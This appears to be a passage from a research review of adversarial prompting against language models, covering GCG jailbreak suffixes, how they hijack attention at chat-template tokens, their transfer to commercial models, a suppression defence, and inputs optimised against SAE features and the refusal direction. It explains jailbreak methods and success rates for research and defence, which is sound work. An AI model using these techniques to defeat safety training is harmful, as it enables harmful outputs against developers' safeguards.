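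It can be hard to tell whether a made-up word is new to a model. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), seven invented words chosen for their suggestive sounds produced perfectly consistent images, but four turned out to match real terms, such as the Swedish word for "forest". The paper describes the other three as built from fragments, and two of them contain the English words "crash" and "broom".

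### Unrelated and unreadable prompts in 2026

If gibberish works through familiar fragments, prompts without any relevant words should give much less control. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) tested this on four language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They had one model write prompts and discarded any that contained words related to the task. They then tried the rest on the target model and had the first model write variations on the best ones. The search needed only the target model's answers.

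Most of these prompts were readable, with odd personas or rituals in place of instructions. But the researchers also tested prompts made mostly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable clusters of letters, plus a little English to set the format of the answer. One goal was to make the model choose option A on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows how often it did so, in per cent.

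| Model | Direct instruction | Readable unrelated prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 51.1 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 63.9 | 38.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 71.1 | 69.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 99.7 | 56.7 |

The readable prompts often worked as well as the direct instruction, but they were more closely related to the goal than the word "unrelated" suggests. The researchers found them by using prompts about primacy, which hint at choosing whatever comes first. Gibberish had no such theme and gave weaker control over three of the four models.

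Batorski and colleagues conclude that a highly specific output "strictly requires" coherent language. This goes too far, because Cherepanova and Zou used gradients to find gibberish that produced exact sentences. The search method Batorski and colleagues used may explain their failure, since a model that writes gibberish and varies it has little information about which token to change.

They also report that gibberish did as well as readable prompts at making models answer correctly or incorrectly, but the evidence for this is thin. Random guessing on four-option questions is wrong 75% of the time, and models given gibberish aimed at wrong answers were wrong 63–83% of the time. Gibberish aimed at correct answers raised the largest model's accuracy to 55%, compared with 41% for the best standard prompt, but the English instructions about format might account for some of that gain.

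Text can also be unreadable to most people because it is dense. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents without regard for human readers. The compressed texts mixed abbreviations, symbols, emoji and several languages. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was between 109 and 301 on eight models, compared with 7 to 15 for the originals. University students answered questions about the compressed passages less accurately than questions about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

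Other models could read these texts too, without any shared codebook. When GPT-5.4 compressed the documents, Claude answered 94.4% of questions correctly, compared with 94.9% on the originals. Documents that Kimi compressed were harder for every model, including Kimi, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 69%. If Kimi had been writing in a private code, it should have read its own text better than the other models did, but it did slightly worse than most of them. This suggests that the missing information had been lost in compression.

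## Adversarial suffixes that take over a chat model's attention

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial suffix is an optimised string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of such a request to make the model comply. The suffix looks like noise, but the request stays readable. Evil twins and similar gibberish prompts work largely because they keep some words related to the original. The best-studied suffixes seem to work differently, by crowding out the request in the model's computation just before the reply begins. These suffixes work against many small open models, but there is little direct evidence about the strongest current models.

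### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) as a way to find such suffixes. The attacker picks the opening words of a reply and searches for the suffix that makes them most probable. If $x$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and the opening consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_H$, the search minimises the loss

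$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The chosen opening agrees to the request and restates it, as in "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". A model that begins this way usually goes on to give the answer. Zou and colleagues also considered targeting a complete harmful answer, but this would tie the search to a single request and to one of many possible wordings. The other target they considered, the word "Sure" alone, would be too loose, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

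Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The loss is −ln(0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 4.8. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.9. In this invented example, almost all the difficulty is in getting the model to start agreeing.

GCG lowers the loss with the gradient-guided token search described earlier, changing one token at each step. An older method, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over the whole suffix. This change raised the success rate from 3% to 57% when the task was to make Llama-2-7B write an exact harmful sentence.

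To find a suffix that works on many requests, the search adds up the losses for all of them. It can also add up losses from several models, which may help the suffix transfer to other models.

### What the attack achieved in 2023

The table shows GCG's success rates, in per cent, on the two models that Zou and colleagues attacked directly.

| Task | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exact harmful sentence (a new search for each) | 88 | 57 |
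| Comply with a harmful request (a new search for each) | 99 | 56 |
| Comply with 100 unseen requests (one suffix for all) | 98 | 84 |

The last row shows a single suffix optimised on 25 other requests. On Llama-2, it did better than suffixes that were each optimised for one request, possibly because combining many requests makes the search less likely to get stuck.

They also used 388 harmful requests to test whether suffixes made on open models worked on commercial ones. The share of requests for which at least one suffix worked was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. No single suffix worked on more than 47.4% of requests for GPT-3.5 or 34.5% for GPT-4. Without any suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

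Image jailbreaks almost never transfer in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they transferred only between close variants of a model. This would fit Zou and colleagues' suggestion that their suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Longer searches for suffixes eventually made transfer worse, which suggests that the suffixes were becoming too specific to the models used to make them.

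### Suffixes that work on requests they were not made for

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) investigates how GCG suffixes work inside a model, mainly the small chat model Gemma2-2B. The researchers collected 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for one harmful request, and paired each with 741 harmful requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and grades of 0.65 or more counted as successes. The suffixes include intermediate versions from only 300 searches, so many probably resemble one another.

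Each search optimised a suffix for only one request, but most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, or at least 15. The strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the percentage of requests a suffix works on its universality.

The suffixes also did more than produce an agreeable opening. When the researchers wrote that opening into the reply themselves and let the model continue, most GCG suffixes made it comply more often than a row of exclamation marks in the same place did.

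### Which tokens the suffix acts on

In a chat prompt, a few template tokens between the suffix and the reply mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's. The software adds the same tokens to every request. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix can influence the reply in two ways. Reply tokens can attend to the suffix directly, or the template tokens can attend to it and pass on its effect.

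Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to test which later tokens carry the suffix's influence. They took 1,000 successful attacks, blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time across all layers, and counted how many attacks then failed. Nearly all failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking the opening words of the reply from attending to it stopped an attack only occasionally.

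The template tokens do more than determine the first word of the reply. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with "Sure" or with meaningless filler, blocking the template route still stopped nearly every attack. When they supplied the complete agreeable opening, blocking the route stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. The opening therefore accounts for some of the suffix's effect, but usually not most of it.

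Patching tests whether the activity at the template tokens is enough to cause compliance. The researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks that used the same request. They ran each failed prompt again, but replaced the attention layers' outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful run. The model then complied in most cases, even though the prompt still contained the suffix that had failed. Also replacing the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply made compliance slightly more frequent.

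Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute this to the suffix's influence on the template tokens. The patching experiment doesn't isolate that influence, because the replaced outputs combine information from the whole prompt, including the request. It does show that a small group of tokens largely determines whether the model complies. The knockout experiment is better evidence that the suffix is responsible for the state of those tokens.

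### How the suffix displaces the request

To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At each token, an attention layer outputs a vector $y$, which is the sum of contributions from that token and all earlier ones. If $y_T$ is the combined contribution of a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, the group's dominance is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle y_T, y \rangle}{\|y\|^2}$$

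The angle brackets stand for the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score is the fraction of the output that the group supplies, counting only the part of its contribution that points the same way as the output. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1.

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 2), the request (0, 1) and the template tokens (1, −1). The output is their sum, (4, 2), and its squared length is 20. The suffix's dot product with the output is 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16, so its dominance is 16/20 = 0.8. The request and the template tokens each have a dot product of 2 and a dominance of 0.1. A contribution that pointed against the output would have a negative dominance.

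The researchers measured dominance at the last template token. They used 30 harmful requests and six kinds of suffix:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant statements, such as a historical fact
- instructions about style
- forceful demands for a harmless opening, such as a greeting
- handwritten jailbreaks that demand agreement
- 100 GCG suffixes.

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, including the handwritten jailbreaks. The request's contribution fell sharply. In one example, it began to disappear after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all of the output. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this "hijacking". Random suffixes look just as meaningless to a person but did not have this effect, so it comes from the optimisation.

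More universal suffixes also tended to be stronger hijackers. Across 350 suffixes, universality and average dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones). Much of the variation in universality remains unexplained, but the most universal suffixes all had exceptionally high dominance. There was no such relationship in the first and last layers. In a second small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation reached 0.62.

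The relationship between a suffix's universality and its dominance remained when the researchers used only prompts that the model had refused. This suggests that high dominance isn't simply a by-product of successful attacks, which universal suffixes produce more often.

### Weakening the suffix's influence

A model's developer can intervene in its activations, so Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to suppress hijacking directly. Their method ranks all the contributions that the user's message makes to the template tokens by attention score, then reduces the top 1% to a tenth of their size. It needs no further training and doesn't have to detect whether a prompt contains a suffix.

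They tested the method on 1,500 attack prompts for each model. To check whether suppression made the models worse at ordinary tasks, they used AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older model, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results before and after suppression as percentages.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
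|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The attack success rate starts at 60% for every model because the researchers chose prompts to produce that rate, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable the models normally are. The method cut the success rate by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

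The result also supports the hijacking explanation, since weakening a few strong contributions stopped most of the attacks. It provides less evidence that the defence would work in practice, because the suffixes were optimised against unprotected models, and Ben-Tov and colleagues report no test with suffixes optimised against protected ones. Optimising against a protected model might produce suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker contributions, which the defence would not weaken.

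### Displacing a request compared with inserting a concept

An attacker using GCG chooses the behaviour to produce, but not an internal feature to activate. A GCG suffix dominates the legitimate input, as does the "sea lion" perturbation of Zhang and colleagues, but the perturbation also supplies the content of the output, which becomes "sea lion" whatever the photograph shows. With a GCG suffix, the content still comes from the request, so a suffix added to a question about picking locks produces an answer about picking locks.

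The dominance scores describe only the last token before the reply. A model can still answer a request whose contribution has almost vanished there, because tokens in the reply can attend to the request directly. Plausibly, the suffix displaces the request at the point where the model would normally begin a refusal, and the model retrieves the details later. The target opening encourages this, because the model can restate the request only if it still has access to it.

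Concepts may still play some part. An example suffix from Ben-Tov and colleagues contains readable words related to agreeing and to tutorials, much like the gibberish prompts that contain words related to their output. They mostly measured the size of the suffix's contribution and leave open which directions in the activations it strengthens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) instead starts from such directions and optimises suffixes against a model's internal representation of refusal.

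Hijacking at the template tokens also doesn't explain every attack of this kind. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to optimise a prefix placed before the request. On Llama-2-7B, the prefix attack worked 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a suffix. With a suffix, attention in the later layers went mostly to the optimised tokens, as the hijacking account predicts. With a prefix, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, even though the attack succeeded. The other models showed the same pattern.

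Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention from the reply's opening words to each part of the prompt, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the last template token. Position may also matter because a token can't attend to later ones. A suffix therefore can't change the model's representation of the request, but a prefix can. The request's activations may already carry the prefix's effect when the reply begins, in which case attention to the request would no longer mean that the model had processed it normally. This is an inference, but it fits the finding that the optimised prefix received more attention in early layers than in later ones.

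### Attacks on open models in 2025 and 2026

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested GCG on three open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They judged success by two methods. The simpler one counts any reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, and the stricter one uses GPT-4o to judge whether the reply is harmful. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

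| Model | Harmful requests, no refusal phrase | Harmful requests, judged by GPT-4o | Coding requests, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0 | 12.3 |

The simpler method greatly overstates success, because a reply can avoid the usual refusal phrases and still contain nothing harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B was more vulnerable to coding requests because its reasoning relies on judging whether an answer would be harmful, which is harder for code.

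Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but their comparison can't establish this because the three models came from different developers and also differed in their training. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked five models with about seven billion parameters each, and the suffixes' success rate ranged from 11% of requests for a DeepSeek model to 94% for a Mistral model. Training can therefore matter a great deal at a fixed size. Tan and colleagues also tested less than a tenth as many candidates as Zou and colleagues had, so their 4% may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

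*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks by the computing power they use and better supports the claim about size. It reports that larger models strongly deter gradient attacks because the attacks need so much computing power, but offer little protection against ready-made jailbreak templates, which need very little. An attacker can avoid part of the computation by optimising on a smaller model and transferring the result to the larger one.

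Better search methods can also overcome some of this resistance when the attacker has the model's weights. *Claudini* (2026) reports that GCG-style methods designed by AI agents succeeded up to 80% of the time on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with 48% for the best existing method. On a 70-billion-parameter model with adversarial training, they succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82%. The smaller model is a safety filter, and the attack had to make it label a harmful message as safe. The attack on the larger model only had to make it write "Hacked". Both tasks are narrower than getting a chatbot to answer a harmful request.

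The search is also becoming faster. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that predicts the gradient instead of computing it exactly. Where the attacks worked, this version produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes in the same time. A comparison with random suffixes showed that its success was not due to arbitrary gibberish, which agrees with the dominance measurements.

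### Attacks on models behind an interface

An attacker can use GCG against a commercial model only through transfer. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimised ordinary GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 200 harmful requests. The suffixes succeeded 44.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 43.3% on GPT-3.5, but only 5.8% on Gemma-7B, an open model.

On Llama-2-7B itself, the success rate was 43.7%, lower than on most of the models to which the suffixes transferred. These rates probably reflect how readily each target complies as well as how well the suffix transfers. The main results don't include success rates without a suffix, which would help to separate the two. Eddoubi and colleagues also found that success varied widely between targets. Suffixes made on other models worked on 52–73% of requests for Vicuna, at most 5% for Qwen2.5 and none for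 Llama-2, even when success meant that the tokens worked either before or after the request.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-3.5 are both well behind the current frontier, and tests of newer models have mostly used other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The study had access only to the models' replies and used no gradient-optimised suffixes. Its most successful attack, in which another AI model repeatedly rewrote the request in response to refusals, worked on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

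The closest thing to noise that Franco tested was a set of fixed disguises. Some encoded the request or put it in cipher, while others used readable methods such as role-play. They succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. But nobody had optimised these disguises against any model, so the low rates don't show how GCG suffixes would perform. The successful attacks used ordinary language to put the request in a more acceptable context.

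Other evaluations also don't measure resistance to optimised suffixes separately. *aiXamine* (2026) scores GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and other models on their resistance to jailbreaks, but its three tests don't include gradient-optimised suffixes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, looked for universal jailbreaks in July 2026. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5. Those results cover a range of common attacks and don't isolate optimised suffixes.

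Evaluators may have good reasons to prefer other methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe gradient attacks on language models as "still unreliable". They say existing automated attacks are slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely outperform them. But automated attacks have continued to improve. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced a new automated technique in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

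## Inputs optimised to change a chosen internal feature

An attacker with a model's weights can optimise an input to change an internal feature, rather than to produce a chosen output as GCG does. For an SAE feature, the attacker also needs the SAE. Such optimisation often changes a text's SAE feature activations, sometimes by altering a single token, but few experiments have checked whether the model then behaves differently. Most of the evidence that its behaviour can change comes from experiments on refusal, which researchers had already traced to particular directions in the activations.

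### Changing an SAE's reading with one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to search for tokens that change SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Each attack could only replace one token or add one at the end. For a text of $n$ tokens, the researchers ran a separate search for each of these $n+1$ options and averaged the results. An attacker who could choose the best position would do better than these averages.

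The texts came in unrelated pairs, such as a harmful request and a harmless question, or a business headline and a sports headline. An untargeted attack tried to make the first text's features differ as much as possible from what they had been. A targeted attack tried to make them resemble the features of the second text. Li and colleagues measured resemblance by overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z_1) \cap I_k(z_2)|}{k}$$

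Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ list the feature activities for two texts, $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features in $z$, and $k$ is the number of features active on the target text. Suppose a sports headline activates five features, and one of them is among the top five for a business headline. The overlap is 1/5, or 20%. If changing a word in the business headline brings two more of the sports features into its top five, the overlap rises to 60%.

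In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated target. In the untargeted attacks, one token cut the overlap with the original text from 100% to 20–30%. Results were similar for the other models and types of text.

The researchers also tried to switch single features on or off. For the targeted version, they chose features that were strongly active on one text of the pair and inactive on the other. They could manipulate over 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. In one example, changing a word in a headline about Google's shares moved a feature from 9,715th to 9th in the ranking of most active features.

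The attacks consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active on a text. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead features, which no input activates. Each feature in the targeted attacks was known to respond to at least one ordinary text, so the 60% figure applies to working features, not the whole dictionary.

### Whether the model changed as well

An SAE measures the model's activations, but the model doesn't use the SAE's output, so an attack could change that output without changing anything that affects the model's reply.

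To check for this, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in the model's activations. Each probe detected one broad property of the original texts, such as whether a request was harmful, and was at least 90% accurate on the unaltered texts. The table shows how much more often the probes missed the property after an attack, in percentage points.

| Property | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
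|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive review | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Arts and humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The SAE's description of the texts changed a great deal, but the model's representation of their general topic hardly changed. When the researchers asked the models what the altered texts were about, the answers rarely reflected the new token.

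The design of the SAEs may explain part of the gap. The Gemma SAEs set a feature to zero unless its activity exceeds a threshold, and the Llama SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. If the threshold is 2.0, a feature that falls from 2.1 to 1.9 is recorded as zero, even though the activations have barely changed.

But thresholds can't explain the largest changes. In a request about shoplifting, replacing the last word with punctuation moved one feature from 5th place to 53,728th, so the activations must have shifted noticeably along the direction the SAE uses to detect that feature. The probes therefore can't fully support the abstract's statement that the attacks work "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". They show that one broad property survived, but the activations could still identify a headline as business news after losing information about what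 the business had done.

Some of the changes in the SAE's readings may also have been correct. One attack replaced "sales" with "defenses" in a business headline, which raised its overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27% to 61%. "Defenses" is common in sports reporting, and an SAE's features for sales should activate less once the word "sales" is removed.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini replace one word with a synonym. The overlap with the original text's readings fell to between 66% and 73%, so the readings as a whole are sensitive even to harmless edits. But no synonym switched any of the selected features on or off. The failure to switch features on means little, because the test used the same least active features that the optimised attacks had failed to switch on. Optimised tokens were much more effective than synonyms at switching features off. Some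 of that difference must come from meaning, since a synonym preserves the meaning of the sentence and an optimised token usually doesn't. A comparison with random unrelated words would show how much the search contributes, but the study doesn't include one.

These attacks activate a feature, which is the first of the four outcomes, or deactivate one. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a model that would have refused a harmful request complied once its SAE reading looked harmless. The probe results suggest that it usually wouldn't, because the activations still showed that the request was harmful.

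### Prompts built to activate a feature

Researchers also optimise prompts to find out what a feature represents. If the prompts that activate a feature most strongly all mention magnets, it is probably a magnet feature. The method that Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar presented in 2024, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), adds a reward for fluency to a GCG-style search. It looks for the prompt $t$ that maximises

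$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where $f(t)$ is the feature's activity, $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the $i$-th of the prompt's $n$ tokens, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. With $\lambda$ at zero, the search is free to return gibberish.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested EPO on 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, counting only prompts about as predictable as human writing. For 95% of features, EPO's prompts activated the feature more strongly than the best examples from a large collection of text. They also beat GPT-4o's prompts for 97% of features, even though GPT-4o had seen those examples and a description of the feature. The best of the paper's new EPO variants periodically rewrites the less important tokens with a second language model, and its prompts beat the collection's examples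 for 97% of features.

Cardoso and colleagues compared methods on 486 features in Gemma 2 2B without regard to fluency. Their method, ADAPT, starts from text to which the model assigns high probability, then mixes gradient-guided swaps with model-generated ones. It produced higher activity than GCG for 70% of features and than EPO for 79%.

The two studies disagree about which of the older methods, EPO or GCG, works better. EPO beat GCG for 92% of features in ContextBench, while GCG beat EPO for 63% in the ADAPT comparison. This is probably mainly because most of GCG's prompts were too garbled to count in ContextBench. Cardoso and colleagues also gave GCG six independent attempts at each feature, while EPO's attempts tended to converge on variations of one prompt.

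Fluency and activation seem to conflict. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, stronger penalties reduced activation, and a moderate penalty didn't make the prompts easier to interpret. An attacker who wants to maximise a feature's activation would therefore do better with gibberish, though gibberish is easier for a filter to detect.

But the gibberish that activates a feature most strongly is usually related to what the feature responds to. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly GCG's prompts showed the pattern that each of 60 features responds to. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645), and those that activated it more than the best natural example were nearly always interpretable. In another test, ADAPT had to activate a feature for the Marvel films and a feature for magnets at the same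 time. Its prompt included the words "Stark magnet", a reference to the character Tony Stark.

Li and colleagues used a much lower standard for activation than Cardoso and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues only required a feature to rise above zero, and their single tokens often had no obvious connection to the feature they switched on. Cardoso and colleagues compared a feature's activity with its highest known level. The link between activity and meaning was also less clear for weakly activating prompts. It seems that unrelated text can activate a feature slightly, but that activating it strongly usually takes text about the concept.

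A feature's label may also be wrong. Graham and colleagues found a feature whose published description misled GPT-4o, and EPO's prompts showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". An attacker who relied on the description would have targeted the wrong concept.

Neither study measured whether the model's behaviour changed when its SAE features did. Arad and colleagues found that features that track a concept in the input often have little effect on the output, so most features would be poor candidates for such a test.

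### The refusal direction

Refusal is a better test because researchers know of a direction that controls it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it as a difference between two averages:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\mu^{(\ell)}$ is a chat model's average activation at layer $\ell$, over a set of harmful requests or a set of harmless ones. To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

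$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.

Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A new request produces the activations (4, 7). Their dot product with $\hat r$ is 2.4 + 5.6 = 8, which is the reading for refusal. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 7) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has a reading of zero.

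When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. These experiments show that the direction affects behaviour, which the SAE studies above didn't establish for their features.

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because the model lacks an ability. The directions differ, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful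 while complying with it.

### Suffixes aimed at the refusal direction

All of those experiments edited activations. Cakar, Guan and Kehe, in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tried to achieve the same effect through the input, by replacing GCG's usual goal of an agreeable opening with the goal of a low refusal reading. The broadest version of their search minimised

$$\frac{1}{L\,|P|} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{p \in P} \left(h^{(\ell)}_p \cdot \hat r\right)^2$$

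where $h^{(\ell)}_p$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, $L$ is the number of layers and $P$ is the set of token positions. Narrower versions covered one layer, one position, or a single site (one layer and one position). A further version tried to make the reading at the single site negative instead of zero.

For each goal, they optimised a suffix for Llama-2-7B on one set of harmful requests and tested it on another. The table gives the percentage of replies counted as successes under three standards: the absence of a refusal phrase, and the results of two classifiers that detect harmful content.

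| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One position, all layers | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One layer, all positions | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Single site, negative reading | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Single site, zero reading | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| All layers and positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direction removed from activations | 98 | 54 | 62 |

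Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than targeting one site, and that refusal is therefore spread across the network. The ranking holds under the first two standards, but HarmBench reverses it, with 1% for the broadest search and 4% for the single site. With one suffix for each goal and only 200 search steps, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also note that the broader goal may simply have given the search more information.

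Without a suffix, 39% of replies contained no standard refusal phrase, but neither classifier labelled any of them harmful. The suffixes changed how the model replied much more often than they made it comply, but removing the direction from the activations produced harmful replies to more than half the requests.

This gap may arise partly because a suffix can't change the refusal reading at the request's own tokens, whereas editing the activations removes the direction there too. The search also used one layer's direction at every layer, and that direction may not fit all layers equally well. Both explanations are inferences, and the paper doesn't report how far each suffix lowered the reading.

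According to the abstract, larger models resisted both kinds of attack at the computing power available. The published results support this only for suffixes optimised towards an output. On Google's Gemma 3 models, a faster version of GCG produced responses without refusal phrases 58% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter model, 34% on the 4-billion model and never on the 12-billion model. The activation-guided results are all for Llama-2-7B, so they don't show how well this kind of attack works on larger models.

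### What successful suffixes do to refusal

If the refusal direction matters for attacks through the input, ordinary suffixes that work should reduce the model's activation along it, even though the search didn't optimise for this. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open chat models. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

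For each combination, they measured the "suffix push", which is how much the suffix lowers the refusal reading at the end of the user's message:

$$\Delta = a_{\text{request}} \cdot r - a_{\text{request+suffix}} \cdot r$$

They also measured how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction, and how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each factor was related to success.

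A stronger push was associated with more success on all four models. With the other factors at their averages, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three. The push was the most important factor except on Vicuna, where the request's initial refusal reading mattered more. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between a request and the one a suffix was made for explained almost nothing about success.

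The push occurs before the reply begins, so it isn't a consequence of compliance. It could still be a side effect of something else that causes compliance, perhaps the attention hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues describe. A suffix that crowds out the request just before the reply would also crowd out the signal that the request is harmful, which would lower the refusal reading.

Ball and colleagues therefore added the push to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2. The success rate on 40,000 combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best weighting, but fell to about 1% at the two highest weightings. The direction therefore helps the search somewhat, but lowering the reading makes the suffixes less successful when that worsens the original objective.

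Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in SAE features. They looked for features close to the refusal direction and kept those whose suppression made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. They then compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions that the models refused. The refusal features were 73% less active on Gemma and 40% less active on Llama when a disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% less active when it failed.

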